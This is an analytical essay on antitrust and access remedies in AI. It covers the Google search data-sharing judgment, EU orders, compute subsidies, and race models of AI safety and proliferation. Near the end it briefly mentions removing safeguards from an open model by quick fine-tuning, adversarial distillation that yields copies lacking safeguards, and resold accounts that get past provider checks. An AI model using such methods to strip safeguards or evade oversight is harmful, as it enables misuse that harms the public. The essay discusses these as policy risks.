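The most developed American example of forced data sharing comes from the Google search case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and search text ads through exclusive deals with phone makers and browser companies that made it the default search engine. Google was paying $26 billion a year for these defaults. The defaults brought it more searches, which improved its results and attracted more users.

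Rivals also improve when they get more searches. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) points to Windows computers, where Microsoft's Bing is the default in the Edge browser. The extra searches there helped Microsoft make Bing nearly as good as Google.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) binds Google for six years and requires it to give approved competitors three things:

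- a list of the web addresses in its search index, with the dates it found and last visited each page and a spam score;
- the user data behind two of its ranking systems, at least twice;
- live search results, under a five-year license.

Google must supply the list and the user data at marginal cost, the extra cost of providing one more copy. It must offer live results on terms no worse than its other customers get. A competitor may use these results for at most 40% of its American searches in the first year, and for less each year after, so that it has a reason to build its own search engine. The Justice Department and the states enforce the judgment with help from a five-member technical committee that Google pays for.

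AI companies qualify if they offer a product that answers questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that chatbots threaten Google's dominance in search, and that Google must not use that dominance to win the AI market. He says OpenAI, for example, should have no trouble renewing its approval each year. A maker of coding tools or video generators would probably not qualify.

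For a developer that trains only on permitted data, live search results could supply some of the information its models lack. But the developer cannot train on those results, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The index list contains addresses rather than pages, and the judgment gives nobody rights to the pages. The judgment also leaves out Google's separate video index, so it does not open up YouTube.

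Mehta expects the user data to contain sensitive information about individuals even after privacy safeguards, so he barred competitors from selling it or passing it on without approval. A developer with a strict consent rule might refuse the data because the people who typed the searches never agreed to share them with other companies. The order would then benefit its less scrupulous rivals but not the developer itself.

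Google appealed in January 2026. In May it asked the appeals court to throw out the entire monopoly finding, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google argues in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* that forced sharing would endanger privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. The declining limit on live results partly addresses the second objection.

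That month, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing duties during the appeal because sharing was "still months away" and nobody could yet point to any harm (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026)). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data (Perlman's *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties* (2026)). It has also complained that officials are demanding measures beyond the court's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

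The government filed its own appeal, seeking a ban on Google's payments for default placement rather than a breakup. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the leading search engine. The same standard is sensible for AI developers who accept safety and ethics constraints, since they need to survive and keep up but don't have to overtake the leader.

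### Europe's order to Google

The EU reached a similar result without first proving that Google had broken competition law, because its Digital Markets Act places duties on large platforms in advance. In July 2026 the European Commission used the act to make Google share search data and open its Android system to rival AI companies (ABC News (2026), in *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*). Google must anonymize the data and share it with eligible search engines and with chatbots that can search the web (Southern (2026), in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*).

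*Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European competitors get daily search records for five years at cost-based prices. Google had wanted to filter out more than 90% of unique searches. Rare searches are the most likely to identify someone, but they are also the searches on which small search engines have the least data of their own, so strong privacy protection can make shared data much less useful.

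At the end of September, Google challenged the order in court and asked the court to suspend it, citing privacy (The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026)). Licensing is due to start in January 2027.

### Rules for cloud companies

No court or regulator has ordered a cloud company to share AI chips. The closest case is an investigation of cloud services that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished in July 2025. It found that competition was not working well and pointed to further investigations of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. Each company received 30% to 40% of UK spending on rented computing infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched supplier in a year.

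The authority blamed fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's higher prices for customers who run its software on a rival's cloud. The investigation itself imposed no duties. The further investigations would decide whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a legal label for companies with entrenched power. The authority can write rules of conduct for a company with that status and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking them.

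Such rules would probably help ordinary businesses more than AI developers. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text. Moving them out of Amazon's cloud would cost about $5,000 at list prices, a trivial sum beside the cost of training. A video developer with thousands of terabytes would save more, but even its transfer fees would be small next to its compute bill.

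Developers stay with a supplier mainly because of multi-year contracts and chip shortages. A rule barring suppliers from favoring their partners when chips are short would address this more directly. A ban on long contracts could backfire, since suppliers use these contracts to raise money for new data centers.

### Treating compute or models as a public utility

Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, asks which layers of the AI industry should be regulated as governments have long regulated railroads, power companies and telephone networks. No mechanical test has ever defined a public utility, but utilities tend to provide services that other activities depend on. They also tend to operate in markets where competition works poorly because one or a few firms can serve everyone efficiently, users gain from being on the same network, or customers find it hard to switch.

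By these criteria, rented compute is a fairly good candidate for mandated access. It is a service, every developer needs it, and a few companies sell most of it. Chips fit less well because they are goods that a buyer can resell. Frontier models are an input to many other products, but at least three companies currently sell comparable ones.

A utility regulator usually requires the company to serve all customers on equal terms, and often sets its prices. It does not have to prove misconduct first, which avoids the main obstacle to an antitrust claim. A common formula for the revenue a utility may collect in a year is

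*R* = *E* + *D* + *rB*,

where *E* is approved operating expenses, *D* is depreciation, *B* is the value of its investments and *r* is the permitted rate of return. If a regulator applied this formula to a model developer and approved $500 million of safety testing as an expense, the developer could recover the full $500 million from its customers. The constraint would no longer reduce its profit.

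That would especially help a constrained developer, but only if it faced little competition. If there were several developers, customers could avoid the charge by switching to one that tested less. Sitaraman lists the prevention of "destructive competition" among the traditional goals of utility law, and regulators often pursued that goal by limiting entry. An entry limit would protect careful developers already in the market but shut out those that came later.

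### Equal service from model providers

*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes a narrower duty, called Neutral Inference, for companies that sell both access to a model and their own products built on it. Such a company could make its rivals' products worse without raising the price of access, by answering their requests slowly or withholding features.

The duty, which no government has tried, would apply only if other products depended heavily on the model, switching was costly, and the provider competed with its own customers. The provider would then have to give outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, keep records of how its models choose between companies' tools, and offer similar customers similar terms. Regular audits would check compliance, and penalties would depend on the provider's revenue from running models.

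An auditor would compare response times for the provider's own assistant and a rival's, using requests of the same type, from the same region and at the same level of service. The provider would have to explain any gap of more than about 15% that lasted through a seven-day window. For example, if the slowest 5% of requests take at least 2 seconds for the provider's assistant and at least 2.5 seconds for the rival's, the gap is 25%. The provider might have a good reason, such as placing its assistant in the same building as the model, but it would have to document that reason.

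This would help a small company that builds a careful product on someone else's model. It would do little for a constrained frontier developer, which trains its own models and would more likely be subject to the duty. The method of measurement could also be useful further up the supply chain, where an essential-facilities claim over chips currently lacks evidence of favoritism. If cloud companies and Nvidia had to report delivery times for similar orders from developers they partly own and from independent ones, regulators could see whether favoritism exists.

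### Breakups and merger control

Structural separation goes further than equal treatment by removing a supplier's reason to favor itself. For example, a law could forbid a company that rents out AI chips from selling its own models. Google would then have to separate its cloud business from Gemini. The United States adopted a similar rule in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves.

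American agencies have now lost all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and another judge rejected the government's case against Meta's ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp. In the third case, about the software that places ads on websites, the U.S. Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell its ad exchange and release the code that decides its auctions. The judge refused to break up the business but ordered Google to open its technology to competitors (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

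Separation could also hurt the developers it is meant to protect. The government first asked Mehta to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the government dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments. A strict ban on suppliers holding stakes in developers would have deprived Anthropic of much of its funding.

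Merger control can stop a company from adding to its data or compute advantage through a purchase, but it doesn't give competitors access to the data or compute the company already has. It binds only the companies in the deal, and the competition authority can block the purchase or allow it on conditions. In 2022 Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors use, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it. American officials are now examining the purchase of Hugging Face, and a promise to keep it neutral could be a condition of the deal.

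Regulators can also review deals in which one company does not buy another. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, then cleared it. A struggling start-up might still close if regulators blocked such a deal. Blocking deals could also make investors more reluctant to fund other start-ups, since many count on a sale to a larger company if the business fails.

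### Compute that governments pay for

Governments can also buy compute and offer it to developers, which requires no court case and places no obligations on companies. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which researchers can apply to use. It combines government computers with capacity donated by companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The EU's AI factories are supercomputing centers that give start-ups and researchers free or cheap access. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. California's 2025 AI safety law created a group to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute and report by January 1, 2027, but the law did not fund any chips.

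These resources can be compared with a frontier training run. If a run needs *C* operations and a machine has *n* chips that each perform *r* useful operations per second, the run takes

*T* = *C* / (*n* × *r*) seconds.

Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip completes about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large run. The table assumes that one developer has the whole machine and that every chip performs like an H100. The last column allows for a year of growth at the current rate.

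| Public resource | Approximate chips | Time for a run the size of Grok 4 | Time for a run five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot, early capacity | 5,000 | 8 years | 40 years |
| JUPITER, the largest machine in the EU's program | 24,000 | 20 months | 8 years |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 5 months | 2 years |
| CalCompute | None yet | – | – |

Newer chips would shorten these times, but many projects share each machine, so no developer could expect to use all of it. Existing public compute cannot support a frontier developer. A gigafactory would have had enough compute to train a leading model in 2025, but by the time one opens, leading models will need more.

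Public compute is much more useful at a smaller scale. Training a model usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the larger Apertus model needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. JUPITER could do that in about eight days, so in a little over two weeks it could train two such models, one on all available web data and one on only permitted data. Comparing them would measure the data compliance gap in models nearly fifty times larger than those Fan and colleagues tested.

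Public funders can also decide which developers to favor, as Swiss institutions did when they paid for Apertus. California's law calls for a cluster that supports "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, which could allow rules on data or testing. A developer that didn't follow such rules could still buy compute elsewhere, but it would get no subsidy.

### Investment, prices and delay

Companies may build less if they expect to have to share what they build. The seriousness of this objection depends on what triggers the duty to share. Mehta ordered sharing only after finding that Google had broken the law, and he excluded Google's algorithms and ranking signals. A company that obeys the law therefore has little to fear from the precedent. A utility duty applies even to companies that did nothing wrong, so it is more likely to discourage investment, especially if the regulator holds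 prices down after companies have invested.

Marginal cost works reasonably well as a price for data, since Google already has the data and another copy costs little. For compute, it would leave the supplier with heavy losses. If a chip costs $30,000 and uses $4,000 of electricity over four years, a price that covered only the electricity would recover less than an eighth of the supplier's spending. A court setting a price for compute would do better to copy Mehta's approach to live search results. Google already sold such results to other companies, so he rejected marginal cost and tied the price to those contracts. Chips have a rental market that could provide the same kind of benchmark, although scarcity would keep rental prices high.

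Even if a court sets a fair price for access, it can act too late. The government sued Google in October 2020, and in May 2026 data sharing was still months away. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, they become roughly 7,000 times larger in five and a half years. Search changed slowly enough for the remedy to remain relevant, and Judge Mehta could add AI companies to it during the case. An order to share a particular generation of chips would become outdated faster.

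Rules that apply in advance are faster, as the European order shows, but Google has challenged that order in court too. Public compute avoids litigation but still takes years to build. A developer that may run out of money next year cannot count on any of these remedies.

### Access only for developers that meet a standard

A government could give better terms to developers that accept a safety or data constraint. Suppose a constraint takes a share *s* of a developer's compute and the developer gets a discount *d* on the chips it rents. Its effective compute, compared with that of an equally rich rival that gets neither, is

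(1 − *s*) / (1 − *d*).

If *s* and *d* are both 5%, the result is 1 and the disadvantage disappears at any feedback strength. A larger discount would also give the careless rival a reason to adopt the constraint. If the discount applies to only a fifth of the developer's compute, it has to be 25% to have the same effect.

A publicly funded discount for a frontier developer would be expensive. A 5% discount on the payments Anthropic owes in the year after September 2026 would cost about $3.5 billion, more than the $2.6 billion over six years that a US government task force proposed in 2023 for the entire National AI Research Resource. Discounts are more realistic for small developers, or if suppliers are required to pay for them instead of the public.

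The government could instead refuse access to developers that don't meet safety and ethics standards. Mehta's judgment already sets conditions of this kind for security, though not for AI safety. To receive Google's data, a company must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to compete in search, and pose no risk to national security. It must also requalify every year. Similar conditions for access to compute could require a developer to protect its model weights from theft, run certain tests before release, or document that its training data excludes material whose owners opted out.

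To be effective, a condition of this kind would have to cover every large seller of compute, because a developer that one cloud company turns away can go to another.

Conditions can also become a pretext for exclusion. Besanson and Celani note that a provider can plausibly explain worse service for rivals as a safety measure. A supplier that competes with its customers should therefore not decide which of them are safe. Specific conditions are harder to abuse than general ones. An auditor can check whether a developer obeyed robots.txt files, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether its testing was adequate.

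Even fair conditions weigh most on newcomers. The government objected to yearly requalification as "unnecessary red tape", but Mehta sided with Google. He expected established companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI to requalify without difficulty, while new entrants would have to show each year that they still meant to compete. According to DuckDuckGo's complaint in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026), companies that license Google's search data in Europe must pass external audits, but nobody outside Google audits the cost figures behind its prices. A small search engine could therefore pay to be audited and still be unable to tell whether Google was overcharging it.

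Governments can also misuse conditions on access. The judgment does not define a national security risk and lets the Justice Department and the states decide whether a company poses one. The Pentagon declared Claude a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use. Nobody has reported an attempt to use that label to deny Anthropic search data. But if officials treated it as a reason to refuse access, a safety constraint could keep a developer from getting the data the remedy was meant to provide.

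## How wider access would affect racing and proliferation

A successful access remedy brings more developers to the frontier or moves those behind closer to the leader. Developers already at the frontier may respond by cutting safety work, and dangerous capabilities may reach more people. In formal models, an extra competitor usually makes a race more dangerous, though the effect depends heavily on what a developer gains by being first. The risk of proliferation depends mainly on what the owner shares and whether the owner can take it back.

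### More teams and closer rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

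Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or full safety if the result is above 1. Extra teams lower *s* because each team wins less often, so its own carelessness hurts it less often.

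If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. The leader wins, but its safety level can be no higher than the gap divided by *e*. Above that level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With *n* teams, the average gap is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so adding teams narrows it.

The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to show the probability of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

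| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

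For access remedies, the result about the gap between developers matters as much as the result about how many there are. Frontier developers learn a lot about one another from public tests, so their situation is closest to the last row. Cheaper chips for the developer in second place could therefore make the leader less careful, even if no new company entered. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which each developer chooses its level of safety once. In the real market the lead keeps changing, and a developer that loses one round can compete in the next, so it has less reason to take risks.

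### When extra resources make developers safer

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. A court that split one developer into two would run this risk.

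Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off than if nobody built AGI. In an invented example, a successful AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 10 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever builds it. Winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize but still faces the risk of catastrophe, which is worth −0.6 × 10 = −6. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it first.

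More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also raise the risk of disaster when the market is larger than the critical size. In a smaller market, they can make AGI safer because they leave firms room to work on both safety and capability, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains. A firm that expects to gain from AGI also has something to lose in a disaster.

Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Antitrust remedies usually aim to increase the number. By Dziuda's reasoning, cheaper compute for three existing developers could make them safer, but the same compute could do harm if it created a fourth and a fifth. Nobody has measured the critical size for frontier AI, so a government could not easily tell which effect cheaper compute would have.

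One might object that entrants bring their own money and chips instead of dividing a fixed total. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets each laboratory keep its own compute as others join. A laboratory agrees to one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's main scenario, the threshold is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The risk of catastrophe is 53% for two and 81% for four. Gan chose the inputs so that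 it would be 75% for three, so the direction of the change is more informative than the percentages.

A lower price of compute need not add any competitors. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer doubles both uses, the odds that it avoids a disaster change by a factor of

2^(*α* − *θβ*),

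where *α* and *β* describe how fast safety and performance improve with compute, and *θ* how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if *θ* is 1.5. Cheaper compute is therefore good for safety only while safety research can keep up with the models. Whether it does is an open question, and the answer may change as models grow more capable.

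### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, fix the number of firms at two. Each firm can release its product now or spend the first period testing it. If a product is unsafe, the firm pays for some of the harm it causes. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half the market later. The two products may also share flaws, because developers use similar methods.

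Suppose a product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. A safe release earns 1 per period and an unsafe one loses 1, so releasing without a test loses 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 in the first period. Tests are perfect, so the two firms would earn the most in total if both waited. But if the first to release would keep 70% of the market and the two products have the same flaws, releasing first brings a later gain of 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096. That exceeds the loss, so both firms release untested products, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

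If the first firm would keep only 55%, the later gain falls to 0.024, which doesn't justify releasing alone. But when both release, they split the market and the loss, so each loses only 0.02 and releasing is worthwhile. Each firm then releases early if it expects the other to, for fear of missing out. If the flaws were independent, the gain would be about 0.012 and both would wait.

Competition can also cause the opposite error, which Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry, where "entry" means an early release. If tests are poor and the products share flaws, each firm can learn whether its own product is safe from the other's release. Each would like the other to take that risk, so they may wait even when both would profit from an early release. This error is less worrying for a very dangerous model, because it is best for society if neither firm releases early when the possible public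 harm is large and later benefits don't count for much more than present ones.

Forced sharing of user data, as in the Google search case, reduces the advantage of being first and so weakens the reason to rush. But if an access remedy leads developers to build on the same data or base model, their systems will share more flaws, which makes rushing more likely. The racing model includes only two firms, so it cannot show what a third would do.

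### What rivals know and who the entrant is

Together, these models give good reason not to add frontier developers merely for the sake of competition. They provide stronger support for remedies that reduce the reward for being first than for those that add developers competing for the same reward.

The two models have conflicting implications for secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, ignorance is safest. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Their two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use information about each other to judge how close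 the race is, but not to respond to cheating.

Frontier developers release models every few weeks or months, so their competition is more like repeated play than a single race. Jensen and colleagues cite later work in which revealing capabilities usually lowers risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. A government that gives developers compute could therefore reasonably require them to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

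Another disagreement is over whether fear of disaster slows developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it doesn't, because the risk appears in every competitor's payoff and so cancels out when each decides whether to go first. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is high enough, firms slow down without any government telling them to. The risk can cancel out only if developers face it whatever they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can reduce its own danger by pausing, because safety research catches up. Pausing works less well with more developers, since any of them can push the frontier forward while the leader waits.

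Most of these results come from models in which all developers are alike, so they leave out the main reason for helping constrained ones. If high compute prices drive out careful developers first, the market ends up with fewer competitors, who are more reckless on average. Jensen and colleagues let developers differ, and call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is expensive to achieve. In their model, a subsidy to a much more safety-conscious developer usually improves safety more than the same subsidy to its rivals. But a subsidy to one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes things worse, since it can narrow the gap between the competitors and tempt both to cut corners. A very large subsidy avoids this problem because the recipient gets far enough ahead to concentrate on safety.

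This complicates the case for a discount that only offsets the cost of safeguards. The discount keeps the careful developer in the race, but it may also make the race close, which is when caution is hardest to maintain. The discount is easier to justify if the careful developer would otherwise drop out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes by giving private firms a reason to be more careful. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country moving in this direction, but the Swiss Apertus models are too far behind the frontier to much influence the leading companies. A public project would need enough compute to have a realistic chance of beating those companies.

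### Which inputs an owner can take back

Openness could in theory end the race. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research added, so they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan points out that in practice laboratories publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish. The measure that best slows a domestic race would therefore also spread capabilities the most.

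Governments can limit this problem by choosing which inputs to share. The table lists them from easiest to hardest to take back. Metered compute means rented chips that a customer pays for by use.

| Input | How the owner can end access | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Metered compute | Stop the service | Any model it has already trained |
| Access to a model | Close the account | Saved answers, which it can use to train a copy |
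| Data | Demand deletion, which is hard to verify | Hidden copies and models trained on the data |
| Model weights | No reliable way | The whole model, which it can alter and pass on |

Even metered access to compute is reversible only if the supplier can cut it off quickly. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX allow either side to leave on 90 days' notice. If the 220,000 chips in the first deal performed like Nvidia H100s, a customer could complete a training run the size of Grok 4 in about 66 days. A duty to supply compute with the same notice period would let a customer finish a dangerous model after the supplier had decided to end its access. A government imposing such a duty would need to let suppliers suspend a suspicious run immediately.

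The risk also depends on how data is shared. Under the Google search judgment, a competitor receives some data as live search results, which Google can switch off, and some as files, which it can't take back. Live access would often be safer for other data too, but it is little use to a developer that needs the data for training.

An input that is hard to recover after a leak may still do little harm. Leaked search records, for example, threaten people's privacy but don't teach anyone to build a weapon. Model weights are the main concern because they are impossible to recover and immediately useful. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a cheap portable drive.

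### Attackers with open models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026, that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

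This is good evidence that criminals use whatever is cheap and available. It doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened without open-weight models, since some attackers used resold access instead. It also doesn't show that the newest capabilities have spread. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by about six to seven months. If that lag held, they would have matched April's Claude Mythos Preview in about October or November. Keeping weights closed may therefore give defenders half a year, which helps only if they use the time to repair their systems.

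The risk from widening access to compute and data depends more on how capable the resulting models are than on how many developers build them. Public compute that lets a university release another model like Apertus adds little danger when stronger open models already exist. The same compute adds much more danger if it produces an open-weight model more capable than any other. A government could let recipients publish the weights of models no more capable than the best existing open ones, and require a safety review for stronger models.

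### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on the answers of a rival's model, can give a developer who only has access to that model something close to its own copy. At $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost less than $2,000. Frontier models cost more, but most start-ups could afford even ten times that price. The copy won't match the original in everything, and it may lack the original's safeguards.

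OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together against this kind of copying. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They want to detect "adversarial distillation", in which customers, mainly Chinese competitors, extract a model's abilities in breach of its terms of use. Sharing warnings makes sense because a customer that one company blocks can move to another.

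A duty to serve every customer equally would make it harder to stop customers from copying a model. A provider would need clear grounds to limit or close an account, but copying looks like heavy ordinary use until the provider sees the pattern. By then, the customer may have enough answers to make the copy. Copying also helps rivals catch up, and in the 2013 model, a smaller lead makes the leading developer less careful.

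The same cooperation could serve commercial ends, because copying always threatens revenue, even when it doesn't threaten safety. Three companies that share lists of suspicious customers could also use them to keep out legitimate competitors, so an outside body should be able to review their decisions.

### Renting chips across borders

The United States has started to treat some rented compute much like exported chips. Earlier export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still use Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

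The rule could slow the spread of strong open models, because Chinese companies make the best ones. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access. Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm, but the report suggests that rented chips matter a great deal to developers that cannot buy their own. The rule does not affect models people have already downloaded. It may push Chinese developers toward domestic chips and more efficient training, as with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

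The rule would also limit any duty to supply compute. A law can't require a cloud company to serve every qualified developer if the rule forbids it to serve some of them without a license. An access law would need an exception for export controls, and the exception should depend on ownership or a specific risk. A vague exception for national security would allow the kind of label that the Pentagon put on Anthropic.

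### Checking customers

Any exception of this kind requires suppliers to know who their customers are. A compute supplier could verify a customer's identity and owners, ask what a large run is for, and monitor how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which doesn't require reading the customer's data. Most customers could be exempt from these checks. A threshold of around 2.4 × 10²³ operations would spare most universities and start-ups the paperwork while still covering large training runs. A thousand H100 chips perform about that many operations in a week, roughly 4% of what the larger Apertus model needed.

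Checks on compute would miss misuse that takes little compute. Huang and colleagues changed the safety behavior of a 32-billion-parameter model in 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, and removing safeguards from an open model is a similar task. No supplier could distinguish such a small job from ordinary work. These checks therefore do more to stop someone from training a new dangerous model than from misusing an existing one.

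A model provider can offer more capability to customers it has checked more carefully, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The main weakness, shown by the attackers in the British report, is that a resold account carries the name of a customer who passed the check. Providers therefore need to watch for changes in use after an account opens, such as a small accounting firm suddenly scanning thousands of networks.

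To keep suppliers from using suspensions against competitors, a government could let them suspend a customer immediately but require them to justify the decision to a regulator within a few days. This would limit the damage from a wrongful suspension without giving a dangerous customer months of notice.

### Why narrow access is also dangerous

The case for restricting access weakens if the few companies that keep it are dangerous themselves. One of those dangers is that many users depend on the same flawed model. A second supplier helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw. In the model by Choi and colleagues, if each of two products has a probability *λ* of being unsafe and their risks have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are unsafe is

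*λ*² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*).

With *λ* at 1%, this is 0.01% for independent products and about 0.5% when *ρ* is 0.5. A new supplier that uses its own training methods and data protects customers much better than one that adapts the market leader's model. This is a point in favor of Apertus and other developers that accept unusual constraints, even if their models are weaker.

Defenders also gain from wider access. Because attackers need to find only one flaw, defenders have to protect every system, including those of small hospitals and town councils that no AI company would choose as a launch partner. An open-weight model lets defenders examine their own software without sending it to an outside company. Giving defenders a strong model some weeks before everyone else, as Anthropic did, provides some of this benefit with less risk than publishing the weights, but it lets one company decide who counts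 as a defender.

Some developers suspect that warnings about proliferation serve the companies that give them. *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic called for a slowdown, Mistral and other European companies accused their US rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance. Mistral has an interest in making this accusation because a slowdown could make it harder to catch up. The leading companies also have an interest in keeping others out, but neither motive shows whether the danger is real.

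Teresa Ribera, who leads competition policy at the European Commission, argues that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In June she warned that economic, technological and informational power was "increasingly concentrated in the very same few hands" and asked whether this was good for democracy. She also said that American moves to block access to an Anthropic product showed why Europe needed its own technology, as MLex (2026) reported.

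Ribera is persuasive about dependence and political power. A country with several suppliers can survive the loss of one, and a government can regulate five medium-sized companies more easily than one it can't do without. Her argument is weaker for harms to outsiders, such as the victims of a biological attack, who can't protect themselves by switching suppliers.

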